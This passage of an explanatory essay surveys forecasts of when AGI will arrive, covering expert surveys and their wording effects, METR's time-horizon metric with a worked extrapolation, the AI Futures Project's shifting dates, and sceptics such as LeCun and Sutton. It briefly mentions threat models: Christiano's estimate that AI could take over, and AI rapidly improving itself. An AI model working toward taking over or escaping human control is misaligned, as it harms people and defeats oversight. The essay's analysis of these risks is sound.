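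The average of 25% for 2033 doesn't show how many respondents gave HLMI at least a 10% chance by then. Everyone could have answered 25%, or a quarter could have been certain while the rest gave it no chance. The smallest possible share can be calculated by assuming that everyone who gave at least 10% was certain and everyone else was just under 10%. In that case, about 17% of respondents would be enough to produce the average for 2033, and 38% for 2043. The true shares must be a good deal higher, because few researchers are certain of anything about HLMI. For example, if those who gave at least 10% averaged 50% and the rest averaged 5%, the first group would make up 44% of respondents on the 2033 question.

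In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, the median date respondents gave for a 10% chance of HLMI was 2022, so at least half of them put the chance of HLMI within the following ten years at 10% or more. The sample was tilted towards people interested in AGI. Even so, it seems fair to say that a large minority of researchers, and perhaps a majority, gave HLMI within ten years a probability that people would take seriously if it concerned a flood or a war.

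The less favourable wording weakens this conclusion but does not overturn it. When asked about full automation of labour, respondents gave it a 10% chance of happening by 2037, fourteen years after the survey. The forecasts under the two wordings are ten years apart at the 10% mark and 69 years apart at the 50% mark. The wording therefore matters less for judging whether AGI might come soon than for judging when it will probably come.

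### Tasks, occupations and the form of the question

In all three AI Impacts surveys, the forecast dates for HLMI and full automation of labour were more than sixty years apart. Different people answered each survey, so the gap isn't peculiar to one group of respondents. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the dates differ so much.

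They offer several possible explanations for the gap between the answers to the two questions. The HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption, while the question about full automation does not. Respondents may also picture physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or may ignore the instruction to disregard adoption. The most convincing explanation concerns the order of the questions. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then name a job that would be among the last. Thinking about the jobs that are hardest to automate probably makes people more cautious than reading the phrase "every task" does. Respondents most often named jobs in the "computer and mathematical" category, which includes their own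 work.

If that is the reason, 2116 is not obviously the worse answer, since the people who gave it had thought about specific cases. But dwelling on a single difficult example can also make people too cautious. The survey doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, so a writer who quotes 2047 without 2116 is choosing between the two answers for the reader.

Forecasts also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who chose dates for fixed probabilities put an even chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed dates put it 34 years away. A likely reason is that naming a year for a 90% chance nudges people into accepting that HLMI is nearly certain eventually, whereas people asked for a probability by 2043 can express doubt by giving a low number. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they weight both equally, and the widely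 quoted 2047 is a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057. Even the later date implied a shorter wait than the combined forecast from the 2022 survey, which is further evidence that opinion really changed.

Wording can matter far more than this, at least for small probabilities. In a 2023 study, college graduates who estimated the risk of human extinction as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Others, who saw examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning and answered in the form "one in X", gave a median of one in 15 million. The effect on AI researchers' timelines is probably smaller, because timelines involve larger probabilities and the researchers are more used to numbers.

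### Who replies

The response rate was 15%, and nobody knows what the other 85% of the researchers think. Their views matter more to the forecast than any refinement of the curve. If respondents gave an average 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and the others would have given 40%, the figure for the whole field would be 41.5%, and the headline date would be years later.

Sarma and colleagues suspect that surveys of this kind overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions, objecting that many of them took the perspective of people who fear AI will end humanity. If researchers who find such fears silly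 also tend to expect AGI late, refusals like this would make the published dates too early.

The low response rate may not have biased the results much. Grace and colleagues described the subject only vaguely in their invitations, so most people who ignored the email did not know what they were refusing. The $50 payment probably brought in people with no strong feelings about AGI. The researchers also looked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to substantially change the results. They could check observable traits, such as who the respondents were, but not the opinions of people who never answered. A 15% response rate is normal for a large survey of scientists, but the respondents may still be unrepresentative.

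Forecasts also differ by region. In 2016, respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years and those from North America in 74. In 2023, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates still gave dates 11 years earlier than everyone else. A survey with more respondents from Asia and fewer from North America would therefore have produced an earlier date, even if no individual forecast had changed.

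### Surveys that give no date

In March 2025 the AAAI published a report on the future of AI research that included a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them from universities. Some 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would yield AGI. The question was about a method and didn't mention a date, so a respondent could give this answer while expecting AGI in 2030, in 2100 or never. Sceptics often quote the figure as if it meant that three quarters of experts thought AGI was far away.

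A researcher can have doubts about scaling and still expect artificial general intelligence soon without contradiction, as Bengio did in his 2023 testimony to the US Senate. If one more idea is needed, the timeline depends on how soon someone finds it, and thousands of well-funded researchers are looking.

The history of the surveys also suggests that researchers' timelines don't depend mainly on their faith in scaling. Only 17% of the language researchers surveyed in 2022 thought that bigger versions of existing methods would be enough for their field. Respondents to the AAAI's survey three years later were about as sceptical, though they were asked a different question. Yet between the two surveys, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier.

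"Current approaches" is also a vague term. By early 2025, companies were already training language models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason at length before replying. One respondent may have counted this as a current approach, while another may have thought only of larger networks trained on more text. The 76% does show that most of these researchers did not believe spending more money on existing methods would be enough to produce AGI, though it does not show when they expected AGI to arrive. Their view contradicted some of what company heads were saying at the time.

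Other recent surveys also leave out the date. Tech Brew (2025) reported on one in which 51% of AI researchers agreed that AI research will inevitably lead to AGI, while 24% disagreed and the rest were neutral. This is compatible with the AAAI result, since AGI could be inevitable and still require new methods. The 24% who disagreed may doubt that AGI will ever arrive, or only that it is inevitable, and a median date can't represent their view.

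Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in the newest survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 27% chose the current speed and 38% chose faster progress. The two surveys asked different questions of different people, so the difference may not reflect a change in opinion. Support for slowing down is also poor evidence that a researcher expects AGI soon, because she may instead object to what existing systems are already doing.

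### A panel that answers again and again

Most surveys question each person only once, so when results differ between surveys, it's unclear whether people changed their minds or different people answered. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) tries to solve this problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes it as a three-year project that surveys the same people repeatedly. The panel includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers and economists, as well as superforecasters and members of the public.

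The panel's AGI forecast comes from a survey wave conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The question defines AGI as an AI system that anyone can buy and that costs no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This is a demanding standard for office work, but unlike HLMI it excludes physical tasks such as wiring a house.

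The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that these dates come from 205 experts. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expected it slightly earlier, in 2047.

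The experts' 50% chance of AGI by 2050 assumes that the panel will come to agree this century, and they see a one-in-five chance that it won't. Accounting for that chance gives an overall probability of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which would put the even-odds date at around 2057. The calculation is rough, because it treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both. But it moves the date by seven years, half as much as the much-discussed shift between 2022 and 2023.

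The panel was also forecasting a vote on whether AGI has arrived. A vote lets the organisers settle the question without deciding it themselves, and reward people who forecast well. It can also delay the answer. A company may use an AGI internally for a year before selling it, and experts who have heard premature announcements throughout their careers may take longer still to accept that it is AGI. The varied verdicts on GPT-6 Astra show how long people can disagree about the same system. A panel could instead agree too early, out of enthusiasm, but a delay seems more likely. The experts' dates for AGI itself may therefore be somewhat earlier than their dates for the vote.

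Even with some allowance for this, the panel looks cautious beside the conference authors surveyed in 2023. Those authors gave HLMI about a 25% chance within ten years. The LEAP experts, who had seen about two and a half more years of progress, gave about 20% over thirteen years to a system that need not do physical tasks. The most plausible explanation is that the panel consists of different people and that the institute asked them about a stricter event, one that includes commercial sale and a majority's agreement. The sequence of dates from 2060 to 2047 to 2050 therefore should not be taken to show that opinion has stalled.

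The institute asked the same panel members a related question in summer 2025 and again nine months later, in spring 2026, about how important AI would be by 2040. They answered on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. But 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier forecast, and almost as many of the rest lowered their forecast as raised it.

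### The dispute over the panel's scenario question

One question in LEAP's first wave led to a public correction. Panellists read three descriptions of the world at the end of 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. The institute reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance and the slow one a 28% chance.

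Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that even the survey's slow scenario was very ambitious. In that scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, matches a competent assistant on well-defined tasks of up to an hour, and produces songs that listeners rate as highly as a major label's. Bouchard considered this AGI or close to it. Panellists could not choose a scenario in which progress stalls, and the label "slow" might lead them to treat a lot of progress as the minimum.

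Connacher Murphy, one of the report's authors, replied that panellists only had to pick the scenario that matched best, so someone who expected stagnation could pick "slow". Murphy added that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened, which suggests that the panel disagreed even about the present. The point about picking the best match answers the complaint about missing options better than the complaint about anchoring, because the list may still influence people who can choose "slow" for a stagnant world. Measuring that influence would require giving another group a different list.

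Bouchard's other objection, which was harder to answer, was that the institute had published the answers as probabilities. Panellists had been asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The same answer can reflect very different beliefs about likelihood. One panellist might be certain that 2030 will be ambiguous enough for 23% of colleagues to choose the rapid scenario. Another might see a 23% chance of a world so transformed that everyone will choose it, and no chance that anyone will otherwise. Both could answer 23%, the second by averaging over the possible outcomes, but the first gives no chance to the dramatic world that most readers would have in mind.

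Murphy defended the practice by saying that asking people to predict a group's judgement is an established way to settle questions with no objective answer. That is a good reason to ask the question, but a predicted share of votes is still not the probability that a scenario will happen. In early December 2025 the institute changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

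The AGI question of spring 2026 does not have this defect. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of them would agree, so the 80% is a real probability, though still one about the outcome of a vote.

### Fifty-nine safety leaders

The shortest timelines in any recent survey come from people who work on the dangers of advanced AI. In February 2026, before an invitation-only summit on threats to humanity's survival, the organisers asked attendees for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. About 22% gave AGI at least an even chance by 2030, and 73% did by 2035.

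The definition of AGI doesn't explain why these dates are so much earlier than LEAP's. The safety leaders' definition required AGI to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including manual jobs. Several respondents said robots would be the bottleneck, and one would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer work alone. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways, because it requires excellence in every office occupation, a commercial product and a vote. But these differences would have to account for a gap of 17 years, or about 24 after adjusting for scenarios in which LEAP's panel never agrees.

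Selection is the better explanation. Someone who expects AGI in 2080 has little reason to give up a career to prevent an AI catastrophe, and is unlikely to rise to a leading position in the effort. Researchers who worry mainly about present harms, such as discrimination or surveillance, tend to call themselves AI ethicists and don't go to such summits. The organisers said the group was self-selected. LEAP's superforecasters are a useful comparison because they were chosen for their accuracy on other subjects. Their date is within three years of the experts' and fourteen years later than the safety leaders'.

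This doesn't prove the safety leaders wrong. They may have short timelines because they chose this work, or they may have chosen it because they looked at the evidence early and found it convincing. But their close agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the fifty-nine of them read the same essays and attend the same meetings, so their views aren't independent.

Respondents may also be less certain than the narrow range suggests. Half of the answers fell within five years of each other, but each answer is only the median of one person's probability distribution, which may be very wide. In January 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of very fast progress, gave a 10% chance that superintelligence would arrive by 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not have arrived by 2195. A survey that recorded only medians would reduce his forecast to a single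 early date.

### What the surveys came too early to record

Every survey described here that gives a date for AGI was finished by May 2026. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey had used GPT-4 but had not seen models that reason at length or work on their own for hours. The AAAI's respondents had seen the first reasoning models. The safety leaders and LEAP's experts had seen much more capable systems, but they answered before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and before METR, an evaluation group, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as in the past. The survey that Sandle reported is the only one that appeared after those events, and its headline result is about policy.

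It is hard to guess how much a new survey's results would differ. Expert opinion has shifted sharply after the release of surprising models before, and experts had some reason to revise their forecasts even before the autumn. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that models were exceeding most panellists' short-range forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, judged that AI experts had underestimated progress over the previous eighteen months.

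One small group has already revised its dates in public. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless development is deliberately slowed. They mean roughly a system that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The group already had some of the shortest timelines in the field, and it is forecasting automated AI research rather than HLMI. Conference authors might move their dates a great deal in response to the same news, or hardly at all, as they did between 2016 and 2022.

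## The case for AGI within a few years

Most of the people who expect AGI soonest either build advanced AI or study its dangers. In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) noted that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, one of the advisers Karnofsky had consulted in 2016, said in January 2025 that AI could surpass human intelligence by 2027. Company heads gain from such forecasts, but the most detailed ones come from the AI Futures Project, the small research group that published *AI 2027* and sells no models.

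Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI, where he helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, and later ran AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. In November 2026, soon after joining OpenAI's board, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down (*Paul Christiano*, 2026). He put the risk of AI taking over in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%.

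### Predicting AGI and preparing for it

Christiano thinks superintelligence will probably not arrive within the year, but he still wants companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can stop other countries from stealing the results. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) takes a similar position in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", and writes that a plan is bad if it needs more time than that or if it fails when AI takes longer.

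In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than a 50% chance that AI would outdo every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly speeds up its own development. The researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20%, and his median estimate for full automation was 2040. They agreed that either probability was high enough to require a serious plan.

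In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies "believe they could be close to automating AI research", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing that work down. They are the largest group often counted as expecting AGI within a few years, but they made no forecast.

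The signatories' personal comments vary. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that the leading laboratories were "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger of Google began hers with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Both could sign because the request makes sense to anyone who thinks automated research is likely enough to prepare for. As with the 2023 statement on extinction risk, the signatures show how widely a concern has spread, but not when the signatories expect AGI.

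### More computing power, and more AI labour

The argument for near-term AGI begins with computing power. Since 2020, larger training runs have improved models fairly predictably, so models should keep improving if companies keep buying more computing power. Companies are making that investment. Dylan Patel, founder of the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, told Dwarkesh Patel that about a third of the computing power coming online was for two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic.

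AI itself has become another input to AI research. At the start of summer 2026, the tenth of OpenAI's researchers who used AI most were each using about $1,000 of coding agents a day. By the end of August, they were each using more than $7,000 a day.

Growth at this rate can't last indefinitely, because chips, electricity and investors' money are all limited. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) themselves expect growth in training computing power and the human workforce to slow, and progress to slow with it unless AI makes up the difference. Some recent gains may also be hard to repeat. Companies only recently began to spend heavily on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, and this spending can multiply quickly only while it is a small part of the budget. These limits matter more for forecasts of 2035 than for forecasts of 2028.

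### METR's time horizon

To measure what AI can do, rather than how much is spent on it, almost everyone in this camp uses the time horizon, a metric METR introduced in March 2025. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It runs each AI model six times on every task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long the professionals take, that it is expected to complete half the time.

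METR fits a curve that gives a model's chance of success on a task as 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives 80%.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need for a task, not the time the model spends, which is usually several times shorter. The model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original tasks. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

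The horizon of the original GPT-4 was about three and a half minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, reached about 5 hours 20 minutes. Less than three months later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

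The estimated pace of progress depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of this speedup comes from the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task collection, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (August 2025), Ryan Greenblatt saw progress somewhat faster than the historical rate but no very large jumps.

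METR has also been running out of hard tasks. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. In May 2026 it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable, and in November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks. That same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

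### An extrapolation, worked through

Suppose that Opus 4.6 really had a 12-hour horizon in February 2026 and that horizons double every four months, the rate Kokotajlo adopted in the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). Suppose also that AI will be able to take over most programming once its horizon reaches one working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon must then grow by a factor of about 167, or 7.4 doublings. At four months each, these would take 29.5 months, so this simple extrapolation reaches one working year in July 2028.

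Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones matter:

| Assumption changed | Horizon reaches the target in |
|---|---|
| None | July 2028 |
| Doubling every 89 days | November 2027 |
| Doubling every 196 days | January 2030 |
| Starting point of 66 hours | September 2027 |
| Starting point of 5.3 hours | December 2028 |
| Target of three working years | January 2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before | November 2027 |

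Errors in the measured horizons change the projected date only slightly, because steady doubling soon makes up for them. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would shift that date by less than five months. An error in the growth rate would matter more, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

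But a stable past rate need not continue. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that those taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models crossed this easy range after 2023, so a trend fitted to those years includes some easy doublings. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling, so the finding is a reason to doubt the fastest rates but not to expect a halt.

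Real work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and results that a computer can check. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their own companies. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every four months, OpenAI's internal horizon would trail the extrapolations by about 20 months. But Naam also found that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. If that continues, the lag will keep growing.

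The choice of target horizon has the least evidence behind it. METR compares its tasks to work that a new hire or freelancer could do without knowing the project, and says that even an 8-hour horizon would not let AI automate all jobs. The AI Futures Project's forecasters concede that nobody knows which horizon would be enough to replace programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) doubted whether any finite horizon would be enough. The extrapolation is good evidence that AI will soon do much longer programming tasks, but an AGI would also have to do other kinds of work, such as running a business or teaching a class.

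### When AI does the research

Most of this camp expects AI to progress from programming to AGI within a few years through recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, companies can run many copies of it to search for whatever AGI still requires, rather than wait for people to discover it.

This has already begun to some extent. Anthropic reported that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's November assessment of Anthropic that AI is making overall progress there about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. They stress that this is a bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power for experiments, so extra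 labour alone raises it by less.

How much the loop shortens the wait depends on how strongly each improvement speeds up the next. Suppose AGI is six years of research away at the old pace. If research now runs at 1.7 times that pace and never gets faster, the wait is three and a half years. If each year's worth of progress raises the speed by 10%, the wait is about 2.7 years. If each year's worth of progress doubles the speed, the wait is ten months. These figures are invented, but they show how people who agree about the present speed can disagree about whether AGI will arrive in 2027 or 2030.

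The case for AGI within a few years depends more on this loop than on anything else, but the loop could turn out to be weak. The speed-up may be smaller than it seems, since METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and that range includes speed-up not due to AI. A thousand automated researchers may have to wait for the same chips. They may also improve AI mainly at tasks with checkable results, because those are the tasks where they can tell whether an experiment worked.

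AI may also automate engineering without producing the new ideas that AGI needs. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects models to become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He thinks this will make experiments much easier but "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". In his view, researchers at AI companies expect AI to overtake them because they see how fast the engineering is improving.

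METR's November tests give some support to this doubt. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Designing a good evaluation is part of AI research and requires judgement that a fully automated researcher would need.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

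The AI Futures Project has published its forecasts often enough for readers to see how they have changed. Its dates look more erratic than they are because they refer to several different milestones. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it for programming. A superhuman AI researcher would replace the company's human researchers too. A still stronger system would beat top experts at virtually every task and could automate all white-collar work, so it would count as AGI under most definitions that exclude physical work.

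| Published | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2027 the most likely year, medians somewhat later |
| About the start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid 2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
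| November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a prediction that AGI would arrive that year. In November 2025 the group added a note explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year, but that its median estimates had been later. In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with actual events and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

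Then, in April, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their forecast for the automated coder more than a year earlier. METR's revised tasks showed a faster trend and new models had kept up with it, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four. He also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement, and with a four-month doubling time it moves his forecast about six months earlier by itself.

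By August the group had lost some confidence in using time horizons for forecasting, and preferred to extrapolate the speed-up that AI gave programmers at the leading companies. Its forecast dates hardly changed, but it was somewhat more confident in them. METR published its assessment of Anthropic less than three months later. The group's most aggressive forecast had included less than a 4% chance of a speed-up as large as the one METR inferred.

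Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something important. The group had promised to do this, and subtitled its April update "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" But a result that a model gave less than a 4% chance is also evidence of an error in the model. Lifland and colleagues accept this and looked for the cause, but reached no strong conclusion. They said that modelling errors were possible but very unlikely to overturn their main findings.

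They defend their forecast by arguing that several methods agree. A straight-line extrapolation of AI's research judgement puts the superhuman researcher in July or September 2027, and a projection of how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated gives late 2027. Extrapolating what employees say about their own productivity gives mid-2028. But the agreement is weaker than it looks, because the methods rely heavily on data from one or two companies over a few months, and most of them assume that a recent trend will continue.

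The group's full model gives the earliest date, February 2027, and deserves the least weight. To obtain it, the forecasters kept the old model and discarded every simulated future that did not match the speed-up they had inferred. Kokotajlo's version discarded more than 96% of them, so the date depends on outcomes that were unlikely under the old model. The date moved later when they also required a smaller speed-up in May, which is closer to what they think happened. The evidence justifies an earlier forecast than the one from August, but the exact month is not very informative. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change, though he worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline.

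### Dwarkesh Patel changes his mind

Patel, who interviewed Christiano and hosted the debate between Kokotajlo and Erdil, had been one of the better-known doubters. For a year and a half he had argued that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. He had said on the Limitless Podcast that there was a 60% chance of AGI by 2040, and earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away.

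In November, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He now expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's assessment and the companies' figures on their own use of AI, but progress in mathematics had influenced him most. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had given a feat of that kind a 50% chance of happening within 27 years.

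The philosopher Toby Ord objected that AI can prove theorems but shows very little sign of asking powerful questions or founding new fields. Patel accepts this but notes that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so they value a new theory more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies mostly want to know which training method works better. Patel therefore thinks a tireless system for combining known ideas would be worth more in AI research than in mathematics. He gives the example of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. His friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes someone could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

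The comparison with mathematics is weak in one respect, because results in AI research are harder to check. A computer can check a formal proof with little computation, and a correct proof stays correct. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and finding out can take weeks and a great many chips. AI may still be very good at searching for training methods, but it will get fewer attempts than it does in mathematics.

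Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, still says it is "totally wrong" to look at GPT-6 and think it could automate all white-collar work. But he now expects automated research to supply the missing abilities much sooner than he had thought people would.

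## Researchers who say AGI needs new methods, and their twenty-year horizon

Several well-known researchers think that language models will never acquire the abilities Patel says they lack, however large they become, and that AGI will therefore require new methods. They disagree about what is missing, and their predicted dates for AGI range from about 2030 to 2200.

### LeCun: no model of the physical world

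Yann LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, which rejects language models as the route to human-level AI. A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next, which is possible because a vocabulary is finite. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible next frame of a video, as LeCun explains in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). When a camera pans across a room, the earlier frames don't reveal what will come into view. A system that has to predict every pixel produces a blurry average, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

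LeCun wants machines to predict abstract descriptions of scenes instead of pixels. In his design, one network produces a description that leaves out unpredictable detail, and a second network predicts the next description. Physicists do something similar when they predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. If the second network also accounts for a proposed action, it is a "world model", and the machine can plan by searching for actions that lead to a chosen result. Such a system is hard to train, because if the first network describes every scene identically, prediction becomes trivial and the system learns nothing.

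LeCun also compares the text on the internet with what a child sees. All that text comes to about 10^14 bytes, which would take a person some 400,000 years to read, and a four-year-old has taken in about as much data by sight. The comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because people who are blind from birth grow up just as intelligent.

If LeCun is right, language models should handle symbols well but physical objects badly, which is roughly what has happened. In Seoul in October 2026, he said that AI can prove theorems while robots still struggle with chores that ten-year-olds do without training (金融界, *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型*, 2026). He also noted that no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

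But one of LeCun's more specific predictions failed. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no language model, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because no text explains it. Within about a year, chatbots were answering such questions correctly. Text evidently contains more physics than LeCun thought, though describing a push is much easier than controlling a robot's arm.

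The best reply to LeCun is that the gap in robotics may not delay AGI much. An AI that did all office work well could meet the LEAP panel's definition without doing any physical work, and it could also help design world models. LeCun's method is still largely unproven. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, but FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gives only a 21% chance that a world model will beat the leading language models on a real benchmark by 2028.

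### Sutton: no learning from experience after training

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, told Patel in September 2025 that language models learn what a person would say rather than what will happen. Companies then release the models with their parameters fixed. A new employee who sees a customer walk out after a bad sales pitch does better next time, but a language model writes its next pitch with the same parameters.

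In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. Many people cite the essay to support building bigger language models. But Sutton sees human text as a form of human knowledge, so he predicts that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake language models. Marcus called Sutton's agreement with his criticisms "seismic" because the essay had been a favourite of those who advocate bigger models.

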